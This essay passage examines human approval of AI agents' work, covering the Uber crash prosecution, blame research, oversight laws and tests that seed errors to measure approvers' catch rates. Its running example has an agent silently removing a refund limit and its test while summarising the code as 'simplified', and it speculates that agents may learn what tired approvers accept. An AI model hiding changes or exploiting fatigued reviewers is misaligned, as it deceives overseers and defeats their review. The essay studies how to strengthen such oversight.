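Rafaela Vasquez was the operator of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county to decide on charges. In a March 2019 letter, that county's attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). The letter gives no reasons for this conclusion. The attorney returned the case for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

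Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. At the sentencing, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash was only a matter of time. The authorities said she was streaming a television show, but her lawyers said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. If her lawyers were right, Uber's own messaging program was distracting her from the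 road. No jury decided what she had been looking at, because she pleaded guilty.

The US National Transportation Safety Board took a wider view than the courts did. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard to soften an unavoidable collision, and relied on the operator to brake instead. The board's chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the company, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

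Whether Vasquez was a moral crumple zone depends on what she could have done. By the board's account, she would probably have had enough time to respond if she had been watching, though *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, not hours, and the board found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She could therefore have done her job and did not, which is a fair reason to hold her responsible.

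Prosecuting only Vasquez was less fair, because one person's blame doesn't reduce another's. If a night guard falls asleep after the owner has removed the alarm to save money, each is to blame for their own failure. Prosecutors may have had good reasons for not charging Uber, since proving a crime by a company can be difficult, but Polk gave none in the letter. Elish's concept therefore fits the outcome of the case better than it fits Vasquez's own conduct.

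The engineer at the retailer has a better defence than Vasquez, who could have done her job by looking up. The engineer could have concentrated for all ten minutes and still missed that the limit had been removed, because nobody can review 60 files in that time. But the engineer could have refused, for that reason, to approve the code. By approving it, the engineer told colleagues that someone had reviewed it properly, when nobody had. The engineer should answer for that, which is a different and usually smaller fault than removing the limit.

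### Matching responsibility to ability, or accepting it in advance

This treatment of the engineer follows the principle that responsibility should match ability and authority. When an employer gives someone more responsibility than their ability and authority allow, the excess passes to whoever had the power to correct the mismatch. If a manager allowed ten minutes for a review that takes five hours, the manager should be responsible for most of what a five-hour review would have caught.

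The principle has to include abilities that a person could reasonably have acquired. Otherwise, an engineer would be less responsible because they never learned how refunds work. The principle also has to include what the person knew when they took the job, which some philosophers think can matter more than control.

Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility. Before an army deploys autonomous robots, a high-ranking person, such as a president or a general, publicly agrees to take the blame for whatever the robots do. Accepting this blame is part of the job, in exchange for its prestige, much as a ship's captain accepts blame for the crew's actions even when no clear causal chain links the captain to them. The same person gets the credit if the robots do well. If nobody agrees to take the blame, the army should not deploy the robots. Champagne and Tonkens expect the arrangement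 to make leaders careful, because a commander who will face punishment has a strong reason to insist on safe machines.

They admit that blaming someone who did not cause the outcome resembles scapegoating, and rely on consent to make it fair. The consent must be informed and free. Anyone who forces a person to sign becomes responsible in that person's place.

Few approvers meet these conditions. The engineer does not hold a high rank and probably cannot decide whether the company uses the agent. An engineer who would lose their job for refusing to approve agents' work has not consented freely, and one who has never heard how often agents delete business rules is not well informed. The executive who chose the agent comes much closer to meeting the conditions. So the proposal, if its own safeguards are applied, moves responsibility from the approver to people higher in the organisation. It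 also departs less from ordinary morality than Champagne and Tonkens suggest, because an executive who authorises an agent's use has helped to cause what the agent does. The executive's responsibility therefore does not rest only on having agreed to accept it.

The opposing view is partly right even about the engineer. A person who takes a well-paid approval role, knows that proper review is impossible and says nothing for a year is answerable for going along with it. The tracing condition also supports this, because the responsibility goes back to an earlier choice that the person understood. Companies that create such roles should therefore expect to share the blame for what the approvers let through. According to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Amazon reportedly requires its junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer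 to sign off on AI-assisted changes. This adds a check by more capable people if the senior engineers have time to read the changes, but otherwise it mainly puts a senior engineer's name on them.

### Experiments on blame

Experiments suggest that people blame a machine less when a person was also at fault. Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a person and an automated car shared control. When only one had made a mistake, participants put more blame on that one, whether it was the person or the car. When both had, participants blamed the car less. An approver who misses an agent's error is in the second situation, because both have made a mistake.

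Blame also depends on whether the person followed the AI system. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI system advised a doctor on treatment and the patient was then harmed. Participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. They were not similarly lenient toward a doctor who rejected advice to give unusual care and gave standard care instead. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) described a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed. About 73 percent of participants sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the bleed, compared with 50 percent if the AI had missed it too.

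These results suggest that approvers who expect blame mainly for departing from the machine's advice have a reason to agree with it, even when their own judgement is better. The radiologist study also suggests that automated warnings can increase an approver's exposure to blame, because every logged flag they overruled or never opened can count against them later, including the many that were false alarms.

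All three experiments used invented cases, and the participants had nothing at stake. In the two medical experiments, participants judged only the doctor, so the results cannot show how people would divide the blame among the doctor, the hospital and the software's maker. The public's readiness to blame someone also doesn't prove that the person deserves it. But jurors come from the same public, so an approver cannot count on a court to notice that a manager had allowed only ten minutes.

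### Green's case against human oversight rules

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials may depart from an algorithm's output, and others required meaningful human input. Green found that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests people cannot.

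His second criticism follows from the first. If oversight does not work, a rule that requires it makes a flawed system look safe. Suppose a city council would reject a system in which a risk score alone decides which families lose a benefit, but accepts it once the vendor adds a caseworker who may overrule the score. In practice the caseworker nearly always follows the score. When a family wrongly loses its benefit, the vendor can say that a caseworker made the decision, and the city can say that it followed the oversight policy. The legal requirement for oversight has then made the caseworker a moral crumple zone. Green writes that such policies create "a false sense of security" and let vendors and agencies escape accountability.

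He would replace human oversight with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the justification before the agency could adopt the system.

One reply is that lawmakers can write better rules. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) shares much of Green's diagnosis but draws a milder conclusion. In Spatola's own research, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on ones that supported their thinking, and that reliance later made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. Spatola argues that agencies should test whether reviewers can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, monitor over-reliance once the system is in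 use, and make sure that reviewers can overrule it in practice. These details matter now because several American states, including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, are adopting rules on public-sector AI that require human review.

Another reply is that Green's remedy also consists of approval. A council that votes on an agency's justification did not write the document or build the system, and the agency chose what to include. All the doubts about approvers apply to the council too. It does have advantages over a caseworker, because it decides once per system instead of hundreds of times a week, can take months, and can hear from the system's opponents. Johann Laux, a legal scholar who has written on oversight under the EU's AI law, combines the two approaches by designing institutions on the assumption that their overseers cannot simply be trusted. For instance, several people decide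 together and others review their work.

Green's evidence also covers only whether people correct a machine's mistakes. A caseworker who catches few mistakes may still be worth having, because people can explain their circumstances to the caseworker.

These replies limit Green's argument without refuting it. He would let agencies keep human oversight if they had evidence that it works. His main point is that the agency should have to provide that evidence, whereas at present it can install a reviewer and leave its critics to show that the review is empty. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, give a usable standard for what the agency would have to show. Approval is substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually overrule or escalate a recommendation.

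### Five legal tests

The following rules cover decisions about people, so none of them applies to the refund code, which is a change to software. Suppose the retailer also lets customers pay in instalments. An agent assesses the applications and proposes to refuse 60. An employee approves all 60 refusals in ten minutes, or ten seconds each, relying on the agent's report that every application went through the required checks.

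In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's example is the refusal of an online credit application. Read literally, "solely" means that the right no longer applies once a person is involved in the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* objects that companies can avoid the protection just by setting up a department of human reviewers.

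The 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities is stricter. Under it, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's results without influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated. The employee with the 60 refusals has the authority to change them, but cannot consider all the relevant data in ten seconds, so this review would not meet the standard.

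In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court held that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained what the reviewers knew or were qualified to judge. The court thus put the burden of proof on the organisation that claims to have a human in the loop, as Green wants.

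The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would not count as having decided anything and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

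This test concerns real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. It measures how far the outcome depends on the machine's contribution and gives no weight to a person who merely passes it on. If the retailer bought its credit scores from an agency and refused nearly everyone with a low one, the employee's approval would not change the legal position. Whether the ruling covers a recommendation the retailer produces itself is less certain, because the court's reasoning about the gap depends on there being two companies.

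The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which covers token review. The Act's provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful" any further, but ministers may specify by regulation what counts. In earlier guidance, the UK's data protection regulator expected reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation and to have the competence to go against it. Ten seconds of review per applicant would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

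If human review isn't meaningful, the legal consequences are milder in Britain than in the EU. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company may make solely automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The British Act generally allows them, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The company must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the outcome. So the retailer could drop the sham review, admit that the agent decides, and offer a proper human review to applicants who complain, which might protect them better than 60 reflex approvals.

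Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

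These duties concern what an overseer is able to do, and Article 14 does not generally require anyone to have examined a particular decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A well-designed credit system could therefore comply with Article 14 even though the retailer's employee clicked through 60 refusals. The retailer might still breach Article 26 if ten minutes is all the support the employee gets. For now it would breach neither, because the duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and hiring,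 and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

California's test is the most demanding of the five, but it covers a much narrower kind of decision. Under a state law known as SB 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer may use AI to help review requests for treatment, but the AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The clinician must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

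If the 60 refusals were denials of treatment and the employee were a doctor with the right licence and full power to decide, the review would still break the law, because nobody can consider three kinds of information about a patient in ten seconds. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, which would fall even further short of what the law requires, though an insurer might argue that comparing a diagnosis with a list is not a judgement of medical necessity.

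| Rule | Presence | Power to overrule | Competence | Time | Actual scrutiny | The ten-minute review of 60 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Fails |
| SCHUFA ruling | Not enough | Not tested | Not tested | Not stated | Indirectly, by how strongly the decision depends on the score | Fails if an outside score settles nearly every case |
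| UK Act of 2025 | Yes | In guidance | In guidance | Not stated | Yes, as "meaningful" involvement | Probably fails |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Only for biometric identification | May pass |
| California's SB 1120 | Yes, a licensed clinician | Yes, the clinician decides | Yes, in the specific clinical issues | Not stated | Yes | Fails, even if the reviewer is a doctor |

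None of the five sets a minimum time, which is sensible, because some cases take a minute and others a day. Time is still the easiest part of a review for an outsider to measure, but an applicant who receives a refusal letter with an employee's name on it cannot tell whether the employee spent ten seconds or an hour on the case. The figures on Cigna became public only because journalists obtained internal documents. Regulators and courts can enforce rules that require actual scrutiny only to the extent that they have access to such records.

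When a review fails these tests, the legal duties fall on the company that decides how to use people's data, the developer and user of a high-risk system, or the insurer, not on the employee who clicked "approve". In this respect the rules protect approvers better than criminal law protected Vasquez, because they place responsibility on organisations that can change the conditions of review. They don't stop a company from dismissing the employee afterwards.

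## How to make approval a working check and test it

A company that wants its approvers to stop faults, and not only take responsibility for them, needs to change how it asks for approval and test whether the change works. To test it, the company can plant known faults among the agent's real proposals and count how many the approvers catch. The test is necessary because a redesigned approval step can make people feel more careful without helping them catch more faults.

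Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies in six groups. Some make the approver think before deciding, and others change which decisions reach a person. The rest concern monitoring, training, working hours and the choice of approver. They label two remedies as their own new ideas but do not indicate which of the others anyone has tested. According to Dhanorkar and colleagues, most research on AI oversight is either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or concepts and frameworks. Many sensible remedies may therefore never have been tested with people who approve an agent's work.

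The remedies address premise 3, that people who take little part in the work lose the ability to judge it, and premise 4, that review at the moment of approval does not restore that ability. They do not address premises 1 and 2, because those set the standard that approvers have to meet. They also leave out premise 5, because it concerns powers outside the approval, such as setting the agent's limits, and a better approval step does not add any. In the table, "proposed" means that Mitchell and colleagues recommend a remedy without reporting a trial of it.

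| Remedy | Premise it tries to make false | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own view before seeing the agent's | 4 | Tested with simulated advice on food |
| Answering questions about the agent's plan | 4 | Tested on plans for writing tasks |
| Choosing among alternatives | 4 | Proposed |
| Reviewing related changes as one batch | 4 | Proposed |
| Reserving approval for few and serious decisions | 4 | Proposed |
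| Regular work without AI | 3 | Proposed, with some support from an older experiment on monitoring |
| Rotation between tasks | 3 and 4 | The same older experiment |
| Separating the approver from those who gain by approval | Neither | Proposed |

### Changing what the approver sees and when

Before opening the agent's changes to the refund code, the engineer could write down that they expect the code to be tidier and every customer's refund to stay the same. This note takes a minute to write and requires no knowledge of the 60 files. It gives the engineer a standard that did not come from the agent, and an auditor can read it later. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such notes mainly to counter anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

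However, people may give up a recorded view when an agent argues against it, as analysts who had already stated a preference usually did in Anthropic's experiment with hidden preferences. The engineer's note would help most if it led to a test, such as a request for an excessive refund, with a result the agent cannot explain away.

The agent could also present several options at a consequential step. The refund agent, for example, could offer the tidier code with and without the limit, so the engineer would at least see that there was a decision to make. This works only if someone makes sure the options include the right one. The same experiment also showed that people who are given options do not necessarily choose independently.

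In batch review, the agent finishes a coherent piece of work and the approver sees all its changes together. Suppose one change removes the refund limit and another removes the test for it. An engineer who approves them an hour apart may take each for tidying, but side by side they look suspicious. But a batch can become too large to read, as the 60 files were. It would have been better to put the changes that affect refund amounts in one batch and the renamed variables in another.

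Mitchell and colleagues also want companies to treat expert attention as scarce and reserve approval for decisions that need a person's judgement. If a company required 30 seconds of thought before every approval, 50 routine prompts would take 25 minutes and two serious ones would take one minute. Users of Claude Code reject whole plans far more often than single commands, which is consistent with this advice but doesn't test it.

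### Thinking before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested whether interface designs they call cognitive forcing functions can make people think for themselves. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave suggestions, but in a quarter of the questions it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

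Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was uncertain. Others worked with one of three forcing designs, which required them to answer before seeing the suggestion (they could then revise their answer), click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Some answered without any AI. Each person worked under two of the designs, and the analysis covered 199 people.

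| Choice of the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking reduced overreliance, but people who used it still did much worse on the questions with wrong suggestions than people who had no AI. It also didn't improve overall results. The averages in the table imply that when the suggestion was good, people who had to think were right about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent for people who saw it at once. If that small difference is real, forced thinking led people to reject some good advice. It is therefore worthwhile for an approver when a missed fault does much more harm than an unnecessary refusal.

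The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore supports recording one's own view first, but does not show that this works better than waiting half a minute. The task also had nothing at stake, and a picture of a meal is far easier to take in than 2,400 lines of code.

The evidence that people dislike forced thinking is weaker than later summaries suggest. On a five-point scale, participants rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with forced thinking and 3.78 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only people who enjoy demanding thought clearly preferred the easier designs. They also gained most from the harder designs, following wrong suggestions 57 percent of the time with them and 77 percent with the easier ones. Across all participants, people who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when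 it was wrong. A company that chooses its approval screen by a satisfaction survey may therefore choose one that leads people to miss the AI's mistakes.

### Explanations

An agent's explanation of its reasoning may not help an approver catch faults. In the food experiment, people who saw explanations were right only 8 percent of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Every suggestion came with an explanation, so this does not prove that the explanations did harm, but they clearly did not protect people from bad advice.

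Buçinca and colleagues review earlier studies that also found that explanations did not help people detect wrong recommendations. People may treat an explanation as a sign of competence instead of checking what it claims. Mitchell and colleagues add that the explanation can be wrong. It can also leave out what matters, as the agent's summary of the refund code did. An explanation is more useful when it points to something the engineer can check quickly, such as the line that enforces the limit.

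In studies, explanations sometimes reduced overreliance when they contrasted the AI's choice with a plausible alternative, or held back part of the reasoning so that people had to work it out. These designs resemble forced thinking more than ordinary explanation because the reader has to do some of the reasoning.

### Trials with plans and agents

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forced thinking on something closer to an agent's proposal. In July and August 2025, 214 people reviewed an AI system's plan and the resulting draft for each of five writing tasks. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered questions about the plan, then rated the work again and wrote feedback.

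One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing reported mental effort. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. But participants found the exercise about changing a step more helpful.

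The groups started at about the same size, but 60 people finished in the group without questions and only 45 in the group that looked for assumptions, so at least a quarter of the second group must have dropped out. If the less patient people left, those who remained may have been more careful reviewers to begin with, and the questions would explain less of the result.

The result is also relevant to Mitchell and colleagues' advice to combine several remedies. Two exercises of the same kind can compete for attention, but that is not a reason to avoid combining an exercise with, say, a lighter workload, which affects the approver in a different way.

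Showing people an agent's assumptions seems to help less than making them look for the assumptions themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. People who read the usual log of steps and summaries missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The tasks differed from those of Ghosh and colleagues, so the comparison is only suggestive. A display that raises confidence but not accuracy could even make oversight worse if approvers become less willing to look further.

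In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained defects that produced no visible sign of failure. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. An engineer can likewise run the whole test suite on the refund code and feel thorough without ever requesting a refund above the limit.

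These trials do not refute premise 4 for people who only read more carefully, but they suggest a better way to force approvers to think. The approval screen could have them state what would go wrong if the agent had misunderstood the task, and which test would show it, instead of whether they are sure.

### Practice, rotation and separate roles

Regular work without AI is meant to preserve the skill that approvers would otherwise lose by only overseeing. For example, the engineer might write every tenth change to the refund code by hand. Nobody knows how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors whose detection rate fell after AI was introduced had still done many examinations without it, so if AI caused the fall, that practice did not prevent it.

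A 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy gives some support for shorter spells of manual work. People monitored an automatic engine display while doing other tasks, and some took over the engine task by hand for ten minutes in the middle. Afterwards, they noticed more of the automation's failures than people who had never taken over. This shows that a break from passive monitoring can restore attention within a session, but the experiment didn't test whether such breaks preserve expertise over years.

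Mitchell and colleagues cite the experiment to support rotating people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI. But an approver who moves on every month never learns the tendencies of a particular agent or the oddities of the refund code.

Choosing an approver who doesn't gain from approval removes a reason for approvers not to use their judgment, but it doesn't make anyone better able to judge, so it addresses neither premise. The engineer with a weekly target for merged changes benefits from approving them. A reviewer from another team without such a target doesn't, but may know less about refunds. The company can avoid this trade-off by dropping the target, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, and keeping the reviewer who knows the code.

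### What the approval records show

A company can learn something about its approvers from records it already keeps. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several signs that review has become less thorough, but each can have an innocent cause.

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Reviews get shorter, or a large change takes no longer than a small one | The approver knows the code better, or reliable tests did the checking |
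| Refusals and edits | They become rarer late in the day or as the work gets more complex | The agent has improved |
| Requests for evidence | The approver asks for no more when the stakes rise | The agent already supplied what the approver needed |

Review time is informative only relative to the work being reviewed. If the engineer spends ten minutes each on a change of 100 lines and one of 2,400, the second review is probably superficial. Edits are slightly better evidence of careful review than refusals, because someone who corrects a line must have read it, though they may have read nothing else.

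The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* gathered plenty of evidence and still missed the defects. So requests for evidence, one of the two new measures, don't guarantee that an approver will catch defects, though they seem closest to what a careful approver does. The study concludes that no single indirect measure is enough, whether activity, confidence or the correctness of the final work. If the agent made no mistakes, for example, correct final work doesn't show whether the approver would have caught one.

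For the other new measure, a company would check whether the agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its approver shows signs of fatigue. If they do, the agent may have learned from past approvals what tired people accept. An auditor can also compare the agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions, which would have shown that the "simplified" refund code no longer had a limit.

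### Seeded errors and their precedents

The company can measure the catch rate directly with seeded errors, because it knows which proposals contain them. To test this on the refund code, it would take a sound proposal, remove a limit or add another fault that matters, and let the agent write its usual summary. It would mix the faulty proposal with real ones at unpredictable times. If the engineer approved it, the system would block the merge and tell the engineer what they had missed.

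The summary accompanying a seeded error matters as much as the error itself. An awkward or missing explanation would make the error easier to catch than a real one, so the test would overestimate how well the approver catches real errors.

American regulators already require comparable tests elsewhere, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. The Transportation Security Administration inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records how often screeners spot them. The weapons exist only on the screen, so missing one puts nobody in danger. But collecting results is not enough, and in 2016 the US Government Accountability Office told the agency to make sure its testing data were complete and to use them fully for training and operations.

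Clinical laboratories must process test samples without being told the correct results, or face sanctions. Staff usually know which samples are tests, though they have to handle them like those of ordinary patients, so the results show whether staff can get the right answer. Airport X-ray screeners don't know when a fake weapon will appear, so their results come closer to showing whether they get the right answer on an ordinary day.

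A company could test its approvers both with and without warning them about errors. Suppose an engineer catches 30 percent of errors without a warning but 80 percent after being told that the next ten proposals contain some. The engineer has the skill but doesn't use it in daily work, so the company needs to fix problems with time, workload and attention. If the engineer catches 30 percent either way, more time for the same kind of reading will probably not help, and the company should look at training or better checks.

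### A worked example

Suppose the retailer seeds 40 errors over several months and the engineer catches 12. The measured catch rate is 12/40, or 30 percent. Chance plays a part in such a small test, and a standard way to allow for it is Wilson's interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured rate of 0.3, *n* is the number of errors, 40, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The interval is roughly 18 to 45 percent. The retailer can be fairly confident that the engineer misses more than half of errors like these, but cannot tell whether the engineer catches one in five or two in five. With 400 seeded errors and the same rate, the interval would shrink to about 26 to 35 percent.

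Even a test with only 40 seeded errors takes 16 weeks if the engineer reviews 50 proposals a week and one in 20 is a seeded error. A team of eight would finish in two weeks, but the result would measure the team's catch rate rather than the engineer's. The agent may also change during the test. Hsu and colleagues want banks to state how long their claims about an agent remain valid and which changes invalidate them, such as a new version of the model or access to new tools. A catch rate needs the same limits, because approvers who know one version's typical faults may miss those of the next.

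The 30 percent is also an average over the faults that the retailer chose. Suppose the engineer caught 11 of 20 cases of badly written code and one of 20 missing business rules. The rates would be 55 and 5 percent, with intervals of 34 to 74 and 1 to 24 percent, which do not overlap. An engineer with that record would almost certainly have missed the refund limit.

If real errors were as easy to catch as the seeded ones, the retailer could estimate how many it had missed. Suppose the engineer also caught six real errors in the same months. At a catch rate of 30 percent, there would have been about 20 in all, so about 14 got through. With the catch rate at either end of its interval, the total would be about 13 or 33. The uncertainty is wider still, because the number of real errors caught also depends on chance.

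But real errors may well be harder to catch than seeded ones. Test designers can only plant errors they have thought of, and the most damaging real error may be one that nobody anticipated. Seeding also makes errors more common in the queue, and people notice frequent errors more readily than rare ones. This helps approvers catch more errors during the test, but it makes the measured catch rate a poor guide to what they would catch without seeding.

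A catch rate means little without the share of sound proposals that the approver refuses, because someone who refuses everything catches all 40 errors. The clearest test, which also lets a company measure the tracking condition, uses pairs of proposals that are the same except that one keeps the refund limit and the other drops it. The two versions go to different approvers, or to the same approver far apart in time. If approvers refuse 30 percent of the faulty versions and 28 percent of the sound ones, their decisions hardly depend on the limit.

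### Testing those who authorise reserved decisions

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research want to use seeded errors at the companies that develop the most capable AI. Some decisions there may remain reserved for people even when agents prepare everything else. They propose giving the people who make these decisions deliberately flawed proposals from agents, then publishing the share that those people override or reporting it to the government. For example, an agent might recommend releasing a model in a report that leaves out a failed safety test.

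A second proposed measure is the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. No company has published such a test of its human safety reviewers. Apollo has planted failures in records of agents' work to test the automated monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands tested human approvers, but they were hired testers answering permission prompts.

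The public would learn little about the reviewers from the second measure, because the overall figure would mainly reflect how well the monitors perform. At Anthropic, people see perhaps one transcript in a million, so a flaw that the monitors miss will almost never reach a person. To test the reviewers, a company has to put flaws directly into the queue they read.

Reserved decisions pose the opposite problem because there are few of them. Forty fake release proposals would outnumber the real ones at most companies, and each would take up days of senior people's time. If executives caught all five fakes in a smaller test, their true catch rate could still be as low as 57 percent by the same formula. Announced exercises, like those in laboratories, may be more practical. They would show whether the executives can find a flaw, but not whether they look for one when a competitor is about to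 release its own model.

### Cost, surveillance and gaming

Reviewing 40 seeded errors at ten minutes each takes approvers less than seven hours, spread over 16 weeks. Designing 40 realistic errors and making sure that none goes live probably takes more work, and it has to be repeated as the agent changes. Forced thinking delays every decision it covers, which is another reason to use it only for serious ones.

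Staff may object to this monitoring more strongly than accountants do. Mitchell and colleagues concede that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge individual performance even though it was collected to improve oversight. An engineer who fears dismissal over a missed test will hide doubts and refuse borderline work. Reporting results for whole teams reduces this danger, but makes it harder to give a tired approver a break or a struggling one more training, which is how Mitchell and colleagues want employers to respond to missed errors. Individual results are easier to justify for executives who authorise a model's release, because they have more power and other people bear the consequences of their decisions.

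When people are rewarded for meeting a measure, it tends to stop measuring what it was meant to (Goodhart's law). Approvers can leave a window open to lengthen their recorded review time, or learn to recognise the style of the planted errors. Companies can plant obvious errors and report an excellent catch rate. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want outsiders to examine what companies report. Outsiders should also choose at least some of the planted errors, without telling the company's managers in advance.

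People, like AI models, behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues think that planted errors overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. This makes a bad result more informative than a good one. If the engineer catches only 30 percent while half expecting a test, the rate on a normal day is probably no better, unless the planted errors were unusually hard to spot. A rate of 90 percent might reflect vigilance caused by the test. A company that never stops testing can benefit from that vigilance, as long as approvers cannot tell planted errors from real ones.

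### Removing an approval step that fails

If approvers catch almost nothing, a company might do better to abolish the approval than to keep trying to improve it. A useless approval takes up working time, falsely reassures managers and leaves someone to blame. Whether to remove it depends not only on the catch rate but also on the cost of a review, the share of proposals that are faulty and the cost of a fault. Suppose each review costs 10 euros of the engineer's time, 2 percent of proposals are faulty and the engineer never refuses a sound one. At a catch rate of 30 percent, the review pays for itself if an average fault costs more than about 1,700 euros. At the ends of the interval for the catch rate, the threshold is about 1,100 or 2,800 euros.

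If a typical fault costs 500 euros, the retailer can drop the review without seeding more errors. If it costs 5,000, even a poor approver is worth paying for. A larger test would change the decision only if the cost falls between the two thresholds. The average cost of a fault has to include rare disasters like the missing refund limit. These may account for most of the cost, and the engineer may be worst at catching them.

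The approval step may also have failed because of conditions the company can change. An engineer who catches most errors after a warning, but few on an ordinary day, might do well with fewer proposals and more time. And if a law requires a person to review a decision, the company has to fix the review rather than remove it.

When removing an approval step is the right choice, the company should put a replacement in place first. If the retailer dropped the engineer's approval before capping refunds in the payment system, it would lose even the small chance that the engineer would catch the next missing limit.
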